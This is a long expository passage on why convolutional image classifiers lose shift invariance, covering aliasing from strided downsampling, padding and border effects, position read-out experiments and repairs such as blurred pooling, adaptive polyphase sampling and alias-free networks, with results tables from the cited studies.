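The last wave repeats every two cells, which is too short for a stride of 2. It equals −0.25 on every even cell and +0.25 on every odd cell, so after sampling it looks like a constant. This shifts the average from 0.75 to 0.5 when the even cells are sampled and to 1 when the odd cells are. The middle wave repeats every four cells, which is exactly at the limit for this stride. Its peaks and troughs fall on the even cells, and it is zero on the odd cells.

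Blurring before sampling weakens the short waves. A blur with weights ¼, ½, ¼ removes the two-cell wave completely and halves the four-cell wave:

| | Dense signal (repeats) | Kept before the shift | Kept after the shift | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 and 1 |
| Blur | 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75 | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.75 |

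The averages now agree, although the individual cells still differ. Azulay and Weiss state the general condition. They call a response $r$ "shiftable" if its value at every position $x$ follows by interpolation from its values at the sampled positions $x_i$:

$$r(x) = \sum_i B(x-x_i)\, r(x_i),$$

where $B$ is a fixed interpolating function. Summing over all positions gives

$$\sum_x r(x) = \sum_i r(x_i) \sum_x B(x-x_i) = K \sum_i r(x_i),$$

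with the same constant $K$ for every sample. The sum on the left doesn't change when the image moves, so neither does the sum over the sampled cells. By the sampling theorem, a response is shiftable if it contains only waves that the grid can represent.

In *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026), subsampling a feature map directly raised its equivariance error, the relative difference between transforming before and after the network, from 0.134 to 0.217. Blurring the map first kept the error to 0.153, which prevented nearly four fifths of the increase. According to the paper, centred kernel alignment, a common score of similarity between two sets of activations, doesn't detect aliasing, so a researcher who relies on it to compare shifted inputs could miss the effect.

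### Why a ReLU spoils the repair

If a network were linear, blurring before each downsampling step would be enough, because no later layer could bring back the short waves. But a ReLU can bring them back because it cuts a smooth wave off at zero, leaving sharp corners that contain waves of all lengths, including very short ones.

Azulay and Weiss give an example with a single bright cell, which they blur with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and then sample with a stride of 2. At one position the samples are 0, 4, 4, 0, and after a shift of one cell they are 1, 6, 1, 0. Both sets add up to 8, as the theory predicts. Subtracting 5 and applying a ReLU turns the first set into 0, 0, 0, 0 and the second into 0, 1, 0, 0. (The paper prints 6 instead of 1, apparently by mistake, but the two sums differ either way.) A detector with this threshold therefore responds to the bright cell at one position but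 not at the next, even though the blur made the sums equal before the threshold.

A stronger blur does not eliminate the error. Chaman and Dokmanić show this with a cosine wave of length $N$ cells, which contains no short waves and so needs no blur. They sample it with a stride of 2 and apply a ReLU. The activations add up to $\cos(2\pi/N)/\sin(2\pi/N)$ for the original wave and $1/\sin(2\pi/N)$ after a one-cell shift. For a wave of 16 cells these sums are 2.41 and 2.61, a difference of about 8%. For a wave of 32 cells the difference is about 2%, so the error is smaller for smoother maps, but it never reaches zero. A second blur after the ReLU doesn't help either, because the layer has already discarded the cells that the blur would need.

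Chaman and Dokmanić also argue that short waves aren't the whole explanation, because a polynomial also creates them but, according to their theorem, leaves the two sums equal. The theorem holds for squares but can fail for cubes. Take the smooth wave 1, ½, −½, −1, −½, ½, whose even cells are 1, −½, −½ and whose odd cells are ½, −1, ½. The squares add up to 1.5 on both grids, but the cubes add up to 0.75 on one and −0.75 on the other. This difference does come from aliasing, because cubing creates a short wave that looks constant on each grid.

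A polynomial activation shortens waves only by a fixed factor. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry) uses this to remove aliasing completely. The method interpolates the feature map onto a finer grid, applies the polynomial there, blurs the result, and returns it to the original grid. No finite grid is fine enough to remove all aliasing with a ReLU, although *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) reports that temporarily doubling the resolution gives high-quality equivariance in practice.

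The order of the layers therefore matters. Azulay and Weiss point out that if only the last layer were strided, a suitable blur before it would guarantee a shiftable result. Real classifiers downsample early to save computation and then apply many ReLUs to the coarse maps. Both how much their outputs change under shifts and how much adding blurs helps depend on their learned weights.

The proof of equivariance doesn't cover shifts by a fraction of a pixel, and these cause problems even without any stride. In *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella (2025) explain that a ReLU commutes with whole-pixel shifts but not with continuous translations. They tested normalisation layers, which rescale activations between convolutions, for equivariance to both kinds of shift, using feature maps from ResNet-18.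 Batch normalisation, the type ResNets use, passed both tests. A type that rescales each position separately, used in the classifier ConvNeXt, passed for whole-pixel shifts, but its error for arbitrary translations was about 2,000 times that of batch normalisation. A third type, which learns its own scale and offset for each position, failed both tests badly, as expected, since it gives up weight sharing.

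### One detector, read at wide intervals

A larger stride only spaces the windows further apart. Every cell in a channel still applies the same function to its window, so away from the border, two cells whose windows contain the same pixels have identical activations, just as they do with stride 1.

Azulay and Weiss prove a precise version of this. If we remove a layer's stride $s$ and spread the filter weights in all later layers apart by the same factor, leaving gaps between them, the new network computes a dense map, with a value at every position. The original network's map consists of every $s$-th value of that map. Repeating this for each strided layer gives a dense version of any deep channel that is fully equivariant, ignoring padding. The original channel's map contains the dense channel's values at intervals of the total stride.

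Suppose a wheel appears on a plain background at pixel $p$ of a row, and let $g(d)$ be the response of a cell when the wheel lies $d$ pixels from the cell's centre. With a total stride of 32, cell $k$ has the activation

$$h_k = g(p - 32k).$$

Every cell has the same $g$, so wheels at pixels 96 and 128 produce the same activations, shifted by one cell. A wheel at pixel 112 lies halfway between two cells, and its effect depends on the shape of $g$.

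- If $g$ falls steadily from 1 at the centre to 0 at a distance of 32 pixels, a centred wheel gives one cell an activation of 1, and a wheel halfway between two cells gives each of them 0.5. The sum is 1 at every position, but the maximum varies between 0.5 and 1.
- If $g$ is 1 at the centre and 0 elsewhere, the channel responds to the wheel at one position in 32 and misses it at the other 31. Azulay and Weiss use a part detector of this kind, with a stride of 2, to show how a sharply tuned feature map loses its invariance.

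In the last layer of ResNet-18, the cells' receptive fields are all wider than the image, so they all contain the wheel, even when it lies between two centres. A small shift changes the wheel's position within each receptive field.

The size of an activation therefore depends partly on where the wheel lies relative to the grid. A researcher who ranks photographs by a channel's highest activation may place one wheel above another because it happened to lie nearer a cell's centre, and then look for a visual difference that doesn't exist.

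### How the window, the stride and the image size place the grid

The grid's position in the image depends on the size of the image as well as on the network. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023) analyze this in *Using and Abusing Equivariance* for networks that share filters across 90-degree rotations as well as across positions. For example, if a layer max-pools pairs with a stride of 2 on a row of five cells, numbered from 0, it pools cells 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and ignores cell 4. If the row is reversed, the layer pools the original cells 4 and 3, then 2 and 1, and ignores cell 0, so none of the pairs are the same.

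The pairs match only if the last window ends exactly at the end of the row, the same condition that Alsallakh and colleagues derived for even use of the padding. Edixhoven and colleagues proved this and tested it by training a small network to distinguish an image from the same image rotated by 90 degrees, a task that exact equivariance would make impossible. With 3 × 3 filters and a stride of 2, the network succeeded on a 32 × 32 image and failed on a 33 × 33 one. They also trained a larger network on 224-pixel ImageNet photographs, an ordinary task that did not require breaking the symmetry, and the equivariance error in its last stage still rose above its value at random initialisation.

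Their proof covers rotations and mirror images, but its condition on image size does not help with translations. A layer of stride 2 is equivariant only to even shifts, whether the image is 32 or 33 pixels wide. The image size determines whether rotating or flipping an image also changes its sampling phase. In ResNet-18, the cells of the last map are centred at pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on up to 192. Flipping a 224-pixel photograph puts those cells over the original pixels 223, 191 and so on down to 31, each one pixel off the original grid. At 225 pixels the two grids coincide.

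This complicates the rotation test that Olah and colleagues recommend for families of rotated channels. In a network with this geometry, a quarter-turn of a 224-pixel image also shifts the content by one pixel relative to the grid. A mismatch between two channels of a family could come from either the rotation or the shift.

### Telling phase from distance to the border

When a pattern moves along a row one pixel at a time, a channel's response in a network with stride and no border effects repeats with a period equal to the total stride, one cell further along each time. Padding adds a component that depends on the pattern's distance to each side of the image and doesn't repeat. Shifting the pattern and its surroundings by exactly one total stride keeps the phase (the pattern's position relative to the sampling grid) and changes only the distance to the border. If the response one cell further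 along differs from the original, the difference must therefore come from the border.

The reverse test is harder in deep layers, where padding may affect every cell, as it does in the last stage of ResNet-18. A one-pixel shift then changes both the phase and the distance to the border. Zhang, and later Chaman and Dokmanić, isolate the effect of sampling by using circular padding and letting the shifted image wrap around. The image width must be a multiple of the total stride so that the sampling grid wraps around too. With filters of width 3 and a stride of 2, this test requires an even width, so the same image size can't be used to test for exact mirror symmetry, which requires an odd width.

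Unlike a border effect, phase alone can't show whether a pattern is on the left or the right of the image. At a total stride of 32, for example, patterns at pixels 40, 72 and 104 all have phase 8.

In a varied collection of photographs, objects fall at every phase about equally often, so each cell of a channel receives the same range of phases. If a researcher pools activations from all the cells, downsampling adds spread without making one cell systematically different from another. In aligned images such as the CelebA faces, however, the left eye may always have one phase and the right eye another, so two cells of an eye detector could differ consistently even without padding. Border effects make cells differ systematically even in varied photographs, and adding more photographs won't average that out.

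## Experiments that read an object's location out of a network

If border effects make the cells of a feature map differ systematically, it should be possible to work out where each cell lies in the image from the activations alone. Researchers test this by freezing a trained network and training a small read-out on its activations to predict position. A successful read-out shows that the activations contain information about position, but not that the network uses that information or that any particular channel has changed what it detects.

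### A read-out on two image classifiers

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested VGG-16 and ResNet-152, both trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They took each network's feature maps at five depths, resized them to 28 × 28 cells and stacked them. They then trained a read-out, a single unpadded 3 × 3 convolution over this stack, on about 10,500 photographs. Its target was the same map for every photograph, such as a ramp that rises from left to right. As a control, they trained the same read-out directly on pixels. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and target ramps on new images.

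| Read-out applied to | Photographs | Black image | White image | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels alone | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The black and white images are the strongest evidence, because only padding can make the cells of a blank image's feature map differ. The correlations of 0.75 to 0.99 must therefore come from the padding. Each network must also have at least one channel that responds differently to identical pixels in different cells, which refutes the claim that every channel gives the same response everywhere.

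Position is also easier to read in deeper layers. Read-outs restricted to one of VGG-16's five stages scored 0.10, 0.34, 0.47, 0.61 and 0.66, in order. The larger number of channels in deeper stages may explain part of the rise, but not all of it, because the score still rises between the last two stages, which have 512 channels each. The growth of the border zone probably explains much of the trend. By the rule given earlier for how far padding reaches, padding can affect 2%, 5%, 18%, 43% and 86% of the columns at the ends of the five stages, counted just before each pooling layer.

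### What removing the padding changes

Islam and colleagues then removed all the padding from VGG-16 but kept its trained weights. The correlation on photographs fell from 0.74 to 0.38. This drop fits their explanation, but 0.38 is still far above the control's 0.01, even though an unpadded network has no zeros to mark the border.

Resizing may account for part of the remainder. Without padding, each stage loses a different amount of the image's margin, and the experiment then stretches all the maps to the same size. Activations at the same position in the stacked maps therefore come from slightly different places in the image, and the offset grows towards the border. In the follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam and colleagues acknowledge that a network could extract position from such misalignments.

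Islam and colleagues also trained VGG-16 from scratch, with and without padding, on saliency detection (finding the regions that attract a viewer's attention) and semantic segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel). Without padding, the segmentation score fell from 23.1 to 12.3, and the saliency score on one test set fell from 0.78 to 0.36. They took this as further evidence that the tasks depend on position information from the padding.

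Murase, Suganuma and Okatani (2020), in *How Can CNNs Use Image Position for Segmentation?*, reject the inference because removing the padding shrinks VGG-16's last feature map from 7 × 7 cells to a single cell. A network that has to outline objects from one cell will do badly whether or not position matters.

A control in the follow-up shows how large this problem is. Islam and colleagues pasted small photographs of single objects into random squares of a 7 × 7 grid on a plain canvas and trained VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, to segment them. On a black canvas, the padded network scored 64.1, while an unpadded one, whose last map had shrunk to 3 × 3 cells, scored 9.2. Enlarging the unpadded maps to 7 × 7 cells by interpolation raised the score to 61.9, so lost resolution explains about 96% of the gap. On a white canvas, the three scores were 58.6, 9.6 and 49.2, so it explains about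 81%. Murase and colleagues' objection was therefore right about most of the effect, at least in this network.

The rest of the gap may not come from position either. In the same series of tests, a ResNet-18 classified the pasted object, a task in which the object's location is irrelevant. On a white canvas with a 13 × 13 grid, the padded network classified 79.7% correctly and the unpadded one 24.9%, even with interpolation. On a black canvas the figures were 81.7% and 78.8%. Islam and colleagues attribute the unpadded network's low accuracy on white to lost position information. They also report that canvases other than black produce noisy activations around the edge of the pasted photograph, which would hurt recognition wherever the object is.

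### How much the read-out's scores vary

Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features*, repeated the read-out test on five separately trained networks of each kind. The target this time was a bright spot in the centre of the map. Trained VGG-19s with zero padding had a mean correlation of 0.14 (standard deviation 0.14), while five VGG-19s with random weights scored 0.52. Trained networks with circular, reflect or replicate padding (which repeats the border cell outwards) scored between 0.10 and 0.12, with about the same spread. Scores varied almost as much when the team retrained the read-out several times on one network.

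This weakens some of the earlier results more than others. VGG-16's drop of 0.36 without padding is more than twice the spread that Lin and colleagues found. The ranking of padding types in the five-layer network depends on smaller differences, at most about 0.2, and Islam and colleagues give no spread for them. The results on blank images don't depend on a precise score, because without padding the correct score would be zero.

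### Telling two corners apart

Kayhan used an even simpler network, with one 5 × 5 filter, zero padding, a ReLU and a global maximum. The task was to tell whether a patch lay in the top left or the bottom right corner of a black image. The patch was identical in both cases, and the network classified every image correctly.

This is possible because a filter can place its output outside the map for some positions but not others. If the filter moves the patch's brightest pixel out of the map in only one of the two corners, a threshold on the global maximum separates the classes.

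In this experiment, the zero padding is indistinguishable from the black canvas. Each cell gives the same response to the same window, and the two corners differ only in which windows exist. Recovering the location after global pooling therefore doesn't prove that the channel's response varies from cell to cell. The read-out on blank images does prove this, because it uses the responses of individual cells.

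To find out how far from the border this works, Kayhan shrank 3,000 photographs to 56 × 56 pixels and put each one in the top left and bottom right corners of a black 112 × 112 canvas, then added a black border of up to 512 pixels around the canvas. The test compared BagNet-33, whose receptive fields are at most 33 pixels wide, with ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, whose receptive fields are much larger. Each network was either trained on the task from scratch, given frozen random filters, or given frozen filters from ImageNet training.

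All three networks could tell the locations apart when the border was narrow, but BagNet-33 failed when the border was wide. Networks with random filters could do it only fairly close to the image edge, those with ImageNet filters could do it farther in, and those trained from scratch could do it farthest in. ResNet-18 succeeded as far as 128 pixels from the edge, which is enough to cover a 224-pixel image, where no pixel is more than 112 pixels from an edge. The result for ImageNet filters is the most relevant to interpretability because those filters weren't trained to report location, whereas training from scratch shows what the architecture can learn when the task requires it.

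The experiment doesn't address sampling phase. The two placements are 56 pixels apart in each direction, which isn't a multiple of ResNet-18's total stride of 32, so they differ in phase. A network could in principle separate them by phase alone, without using the border. The phase difference is the same for every border width, so it can't explain why random filters fail at larger widths, but it could have contributed to ResNet-18's success at 128 pixels.

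### The red-and-green test on a grey background

In Kayhan's red-and-green test, full convolution with zero padding seemed unaffected by the misleading height of the blocks. Lin and colleagues point out that the background was black, so the padded zeros matched it. They repeated the test with a grey background. They also moved both blocks together from the top of the image to the bottom and counted how often the predicted class changed, which should never happen in a translation-invariant network.

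| Convolution and padding | Heights swapped, black | Heights swapped, grey | Prediction changes on the way, grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, zero | 89.2% | 4.8% | 96.8% |
| Full, circular | 93.1% | 92.4% | 28.7% |
| Full, replicate | 93.7% | 95.0% | 32.2% |
| Same, circular | 80.3% | 72.8% | 26.3% |
| No padding | 3.2% | 30.1% | 81.3% |

On a grey background, the network that uses full convolution with zero padding relies almost completely on height. Its apparent invariance on the other background came from the zeros matching that background, as one would expect from the theorem about full convolution. Kayhan's broader point still holds because most of these networks learned the location cue whenever the border made it available. Circular padding resisted the cue on both backgrounds.

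Even the most stable networks in the table change their prediction on more than a quarter of the paths. Lin and colleagues suggest this happens because the receptive field covers the whole canvas, which lets the network construct coordinates for each pixel. That can't explain the changes for same convolution with circular padding. Moving the blocks down on a plain background is the same as shifting the image circularly, and a circularly padded network is exactly equivariant to circular shifts apart from the effect of its stride. The total stride is 8, so these changes must come from the sampling phase, and the test measures downsampling errors as well as border effects.

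### Replacing the padding with real surroundings

Lin and colleagues distrusted the read-out, so they measured the padding's effect directly. They ran each network twice on a crop from each of 480 satellite images of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels, once with its normal padding and once with the crop's real surroundings in place of the padding. The difference between the two sets of activations is due to the padding. They averaged the size of this difference over all images and divided it by how much the activations vary across the map. The comparison requires precise alignment because uneven padding in strided layers displaced ResNet-50's early maps by up to 16 pixels.

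In VGG-19 with zero padding, the measure rose from 0.07 before training to 1.23 after. With circular, reflect and replicate padding, it started at almost zero and ended between 1.15 and 1.25. Much of the increase came within the first ten passes through the training data. When Lin and colleagues padded with random values drawn to resemble the neighbouring pixels, VGG-19 still reached 1.24. They conclude that the pattern comes mainly from learning and that the type of padding matters less.

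Lin and colleagues define the pattern they want to measure as constant across images, but their formula doesn't isolate a constant pattern. It averages the size of each difference and ignores the sign. If padding raises a cell by 1 in half of the images and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average difference is 0 and gives no information about position, but their formula gives 1. The formula therefore measures how strongly padding changes the activations, including changes that depend on the image.

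Zero padding in an untrained VGG-19 leaves a faint mark that is the same in every image, so it is easy to read. Training makes this disturbance much larger but mixes it with image content, which may explain why the read-out does worse even though the measured disturbance grows. For someone who wants to know whether a channel gives the same response near the border, the size of the disturbance matters more than how well the read-out does. However, Lin and colleagues warn against using the measure to compare architectures, since each network and layer biases it differently.

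### Many channels or one

Neither approach identifies the channels responsible. The read-out on VGG-16 combined the values of 1,472 channels. Suppose 1,000 channels are each slightly more active on the left of the image than on the right, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and otherwise vary independently. Nobody would notice such a difference in one channel. In the average of all 1,000, it amounts to

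$$0.1 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 3.2$$

standard deviations, which is enough to tell left from right almost every time. The opposite case is just as possible: 999 channels could be perfectly consistent and one could mark the border. A read-out would succeed in both networks, but a researcher studying a curve detector could ignore position in the first and would have to worry about one channel in the second.

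Islam and colleagues still obtained a score of 0.54 from VGG-16 using a read-out with a 1 × 1 filter, which sees only one cell at a time, compared with 0.74 for a 3 × 3 filter and 0.83 for a 7 × 7 filter. This suggests that part of the position signal is in the combined channel values of a single cell, and part is in how neighbouring cells differ.

The follow-up tries to estimate how many dimensions of the last layer represent location. Islam and colleagues formed pairs of images that shared the object's location but not its class or the canvas colour, and measured how strongly each dimension correlated across the pairs. For networks trained to segment objects on a black canvas, the estimated share was 15.2% with zero padding and 12.7% without it. In the other three settings, zero padding raised the share by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. The method adds up the correlations and converts the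 total into a share, so only the differences between shares are meaningful. It doesn't test individual channels, so many weak correlations could produce the same share as a few strong ones.

### Whether the network uses the position it contains

A read-out has its own weights, so it can use a combination of channels that no later layer of the network uses. To show that the network relies on position, an experiment has to change the position information and measure how the network's output changes.

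When the red-and-green test swapped the heights, most networks gave the wrong answer, so they had used height. But height perfectly predicted the class in the training data, so the result shows only what a network will do under that condition. Photographs contain weaker positional cues, because photographers tend to put their subject in the centre.

Murase and colleagues chose medical images, where position should matter because the same organs appear in nearly the same place in each patient. On chest X-rays, always predicting the average outline of the heart and lungs gives a Dice score of 0.81, where 1 means perfect overlap with the true outlines. They then gave a zero-padded U-Net, a common segmentation network, two extra input channels containing each pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates. The coordinates barely changed the scores. On the X-rays, the network scored 0.967 without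 them and between 0.960 and 0.965 with them. On heart scans, they raised the score from 0.850 to 0.858 at best. Replacing zero padding with reflect padding made no difference on clean images.

Coordinates made more difference when the task was harder. They made the U-Net more robust to noise and raised its score from 0.88 to 0.90 when it had only ten training images. They also raised the score of a four-layer network on X-rays from about 0.5 to 0.9. On noisy X-rays, the U-Net did worse with reflect padding than with zero padding, and adding coordinates removed the difference. The networks had trained only on clean images, so the zero-padded one must already have drawn some position information from its border. Murase and colleagues reach the same conclusion because its accuracy fell when they shifted the X-rays far sideways, although such a shift can also push part of the organs out of the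 image.

How much position information a network contains also depends on its training. Islam and colleagues read the left-to-right ramp out of VGG-16 with a correlation of 0.98 after training for segmentation, 0.97 after training for saliency detection, and 0.74 after training for classification. This suggests that networks strengthen the position signal when the task rewards it, but the correlations only show that position can be read out. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (Islam, 2021) provides more direct evidence, because it identifies channels that carry position and shows that segmentation depends on them.

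### Where position helps and where it harms

Islam and colleagues describe position information as helpful or harmful, depending on the task. One task they say it helps is segmenting street scenes, where the road is at the bottom and the sky at the top. A DeepLabv3 segmentation network scored 74.0 with zero padding, 73.9 with reflect padding and 69.1 without padding. In the outermost 5% of the image, the scores were 72.6, 71.9 and 63.7.

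The comparison with no padding shows that some padding is useful. Comparing zero padding with reflect padding is a better test of the effect of position information, because both keep the maps at full size. Zero padding scores only 0.7 points higher at the edge, and reflect padding scores slightly higher in every ring from 15% inwards. If zero padding supplies useful position information throughout the image, as Islam and colleagues argue, its effect on this task is too small to see away from the border.

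Their example of position information doing harm is texture recognition, where a material has little reason to look different on the left and on the right. Reflect padding beat zero padding in all six combinations of three networks and two datasets, by 1.1 to 3.4 percentage points. Using no padding was worse than either. Harmful position information would explain why reflect padding beat zero padding, but so would the edge that a frame of zeros adds to the material, since a reflected texture is still a texture.

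Kayhan argues that location cues harm accuracy most when data is scarce, because a network may then learn an accidental association between a class and a location. With 50 training images per class, a ResNet-50 classified 31.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly with full convolution and 26.4% with same convolution. With the complete training set, the two were about equal. Full convolution also reduced the error rate from 0.145 to 0.083 on a task of matching patches from different photographs of the same scene, again with little training data. On UCF101, a small collection of video clips, it raised the accuracy of a 34-layer network from 37.0% to 46.9%.

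These gains are large, but the grey-background test makes it doubtful that they come from removing location information, since photographs and video frames, like the grey backgrounds, rarely have black edges. Full convolution also applies the entire filter to every border pixel, unlike same convolution. With few training images, this better use of the border could raise accuracy even if the network still encodes objects' locations.

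## Experiments that shift the image and compare the outputs

A read-out must be trained to find position in a network's activations. A simpler experiment is to shift the image by a pixel or more, without changing the network, and compare the outputs before and after. If the predicted class changes, the shift must have changed some of the activations used to compute it.

Azulay and Weiss ran this test on six pretrained classifiers: the Keras and PyTorch versions of VGG-16 and ResNet-50, InceptionResNetV2 from Keras, and DenseNet-121 from PyTorch. They shifted each of 1,000 random ImageNet photographs by one pixel and counted how often the top label changed. The rates are for ordinary shifts, not shifts chosen to fool the network.

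### Changing an image by one pixel

The team changed the image in four tests. For the crop test, they cut a random square out of a photograph and resized it to fit the network. They then moved the square diagonally by one pixel, so some of the scene left the picture on two sides and new content entered on the other two. For the black-canvas test, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, pasted it at a random place on a black 224 × 224 canvas, and moved it by one pixel, which kept all of it in the picture. The third test filled the canvas with colours blended from the photograph instead of black. The fourth kept the photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel.

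The table shows how often the label changed in the first two tests.

| Network | Crop | Black canvas |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG-16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet-121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |

Labels changed less often in the crop test than in the black-canvas test, even though cropping alters the content as well as its position. Azulay and Weiss explain that the networks had trained on crops but had seldom seen a small photograph surrounded by black. With photographs enlarged to about 220 pixels, the rate of label changes in the black-canvas test fell to roughly 10%.

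Labels can also change often when the shifted images are crops, with no black canvas. Azulay and Weiss sorted photographs by their similarity to the ten nearest training images. Shifting the crop almost never changed the label for the most typical photographs, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones.

The two copies of ResNet-50 halve their feature maps the same number of times, so the architecture guarantees equivariance for the same shifts in both. Yet the Keras copy's label changed more than twice as often on crops. The effect of shifts outside that guarantee therefore depends on the trained weights and other details of the implementation.

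### Blurred pooling and the choice of shift

The result of such a test also depends on what fills the gap when the image moves. A circular shift wraps the image around, so it loses no content, and with circular padding it isolates the effect of sampling. A realistic shift takes a slightly different crop from a larger photograph, as if the camera had turned a little. This brings in new content and puts a different part of the scene next to the padding.

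Zhang used realistic crops for ImageNet and circular shifts for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 images in ten classes. Shift consistency here is how often a network gives the same label to two randomly shifted versions of one image. Zhang measured it for standard ImageNet classifiers, then added a blur before their downsampling steps (blurred pooling) and retrained them. These are the results with the widest blur, whose weights are 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 in each direction:

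| Network | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.2% | 82.5% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| VGG-16 | 88.5% | 90.2% | 71.6% | 72.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 85.1% | 88.3% | 69.7% | 71.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.2% | 91.3% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 88.8% | 90.4% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 86.5% | 87.8% | 71.9% | 72.5% |

The blur made every network more consistent and didn't reduce accuracy in any of them, which is surprising because blurring discards fine detail. But it removed only 10% to 21% of the disagreements between shifted versions of an image.

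The same blur helped much more on CIFAR-10. It raised the consistency of a VGG network trained without shifted images from 88.1% to 96.3%, removing about 69% of the disagreements. When the network was trained with shifted images, the blur raised consistency from 96.6% to 98.4%, removing about half of the disagreements.

The circular test was easier in one respect, because circular shifts cause no border effects and bring in no new content. The repair on ImageNet was also incomplete, because Zhang left the first strided convolution of the ResNets, DenseNet and MobileNetV2 unchanged to save computation. These networks therefore still downsampled their highest-resolution feature maps without blurring them first.

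Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's blurred networks. On a black canvas, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time. On crops of atypical photographs, the rate reached 20%. They attribute the remaining errors to the nonlinearities.

### Repairs with a guarantee

A network can avoid the problem by using a stride of 1 everywhere. Azulay and Weiss trained a small network like this on CIFAR-10 and found that its predictions never changed when an image moved across a black canvas, even at image sizes it hadn't seen in training. Its accuracy was about 80%, the same as that of a similar network with larger strides. But the black canvas kept the content away from the border, so the test is weak evidence about the effects of padding.

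Dense maps also require a lot of computation. Zhang estimates that removing the strides from a VGG network would multiply the computation in its second to fifth blocks by 4, 16, 64 and 256 respectively.

Chaman and Dokmanić keep the stride but, like Xu and colleagues, select cells based on the image. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, adds up the squared activations in each of the four interleaved sets of cells that a stride of 2 could keep, and picks the set with the largest total. A circular shift doesn't change these totals, so the layer keeps the same activations. Later layers then receive the same map, apart from a shift, and a ReLU can't turn a small difference into a larger one.

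With circular padding and circular shifts of up to 32 pixels, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet without shifted images had a consistency of 80.4%. The widest blur raised it to 87.9%, and adaptive sampling raised it to 100%. The networks with adaptive sampling were perfectly consistent before training, so they didn't need to learn invariance.

Chaman and Dokmanić then switched to ordinary zero padding and non-circular shifts. They surrounded each CIFAR-10 image with three rows of zeros and cut out a random 32 × 32 window, which could remove part of the image. The consistency of ResNet-18 was 90.8% without a repair, 95.1% with the widest blur, 95.1% with adaptive sampling, and 96.3% with both. Adaptive sampling's exact guarantee no longer held under these conditions, and it did no better than the widest blur for this network.

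Adaptive sampling also has a drawback for anyone studying individual channels, because it chooses one set of cells to keep for the whole feature map and all channels. Suppose a bright sign moves in one part of a photograph while a wheel in another part stays still. If the sign's movement changes which set has the largest total, the layer keeps different cells around the wheel too. The activation of a wheel detector after that layer could then change even though nothing near the wheel moved. In an ordinary strided network, only changes inside a cell's receptive field can affect the cell. The tests moved the entire image, so they couldn't reveal this effect.

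### Half-pixel shifts and alias-free networks

Adaptive sampling provides no guarantee for half-pixel shifts, because they produce new pixel values instead of moving the old ones between sets. Michaeli and colleagues tested these shifts on several versions of ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier from 2022. They used circular padding in every version and shifted the ImageNet photographs circularly.

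| Version of ConvNeXt | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard layers | 82.1% | 94.8% | 92.0% |
| Adaptive sampling | 82.1% | 99.998% | 93.2% |
| Alias-free, without the finer grid for activations | 80.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Alias-free, complete | 81.0% | 100% | 100% |

The alias-free network applies polynomial activations on a finer grid, filters its maps before downsampling and uses a different normalisation. The last two rows of the table show how much the finer grid matters. With all the other repairs but not the finer grid, a shift still changed 3% of the network's labels.

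The guarantee covers circular shifts of any size, including fractions of a pixel if the interpolation is ideal. Real cameras don't meet these conditions.

Michaeli and colleagues also tested realistic crops, counting a photograph as correct only if the network classified it correctly at every shift within a given range. At a range of 10 pixels in each direction, the alias-free network beat the standard layers by 2.9 percentage points and adaptive sampling by 2. ConvNeXt with its original zero padding did worst. This suggests that the border adds to the errors from sampling, but the test doesn't separate the two effects.

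ConvNeXt appeared four years after Azulay and Weiss's paper, yet it still downsamples without filtering. Its first layer is a 4 × 4 convolution with a stride of 4, so it processes the image in non-overlapping patches.

Blurring this layer's output is a poor solution because no nonlinearity comes before the layer, so the effect is the same as blurring the photograph itself. When Michaeli and colleagues put filters before all the downsampling steps, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 79.0%. Adding an activation function before the first filter raised it to 81.5%.

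### Realistic shifts in newer networks

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested newer networks with realistic shifts. They resized 1,000 ImageNet photographs to 256 × 256 pixels, took a 224 × 224 crop of each, and moved the crop by one or more pixels. The main object in each photograph stayed in view in every crop.

Besides the label, they examined the representation, the list of 512 to 2,048 numbers that a network computes before classification. For each crop, they searched 1,300 images of the same class for the one with the most similar representation, and checked whether a shift changed which image was nearest. The table shows how often the label and the nearest image stayed the same after a random one-pixel shift. The last column shows how often the nearest image stayed the same for every possible one-pixel shift.

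| Network | Same label | Same nearest image | Same nearest image for all shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 76.0% | 46.3% |
| ConvNeXt, small version | 96.1% | 83.1% | 59.2% |
| ConvNeXt, large version | 97.9% | 86.3% | 65.6% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 84.8% | 62.4% |
| Alias-free ConvNeXt | 99.1% | 96.5% | 89.8% |

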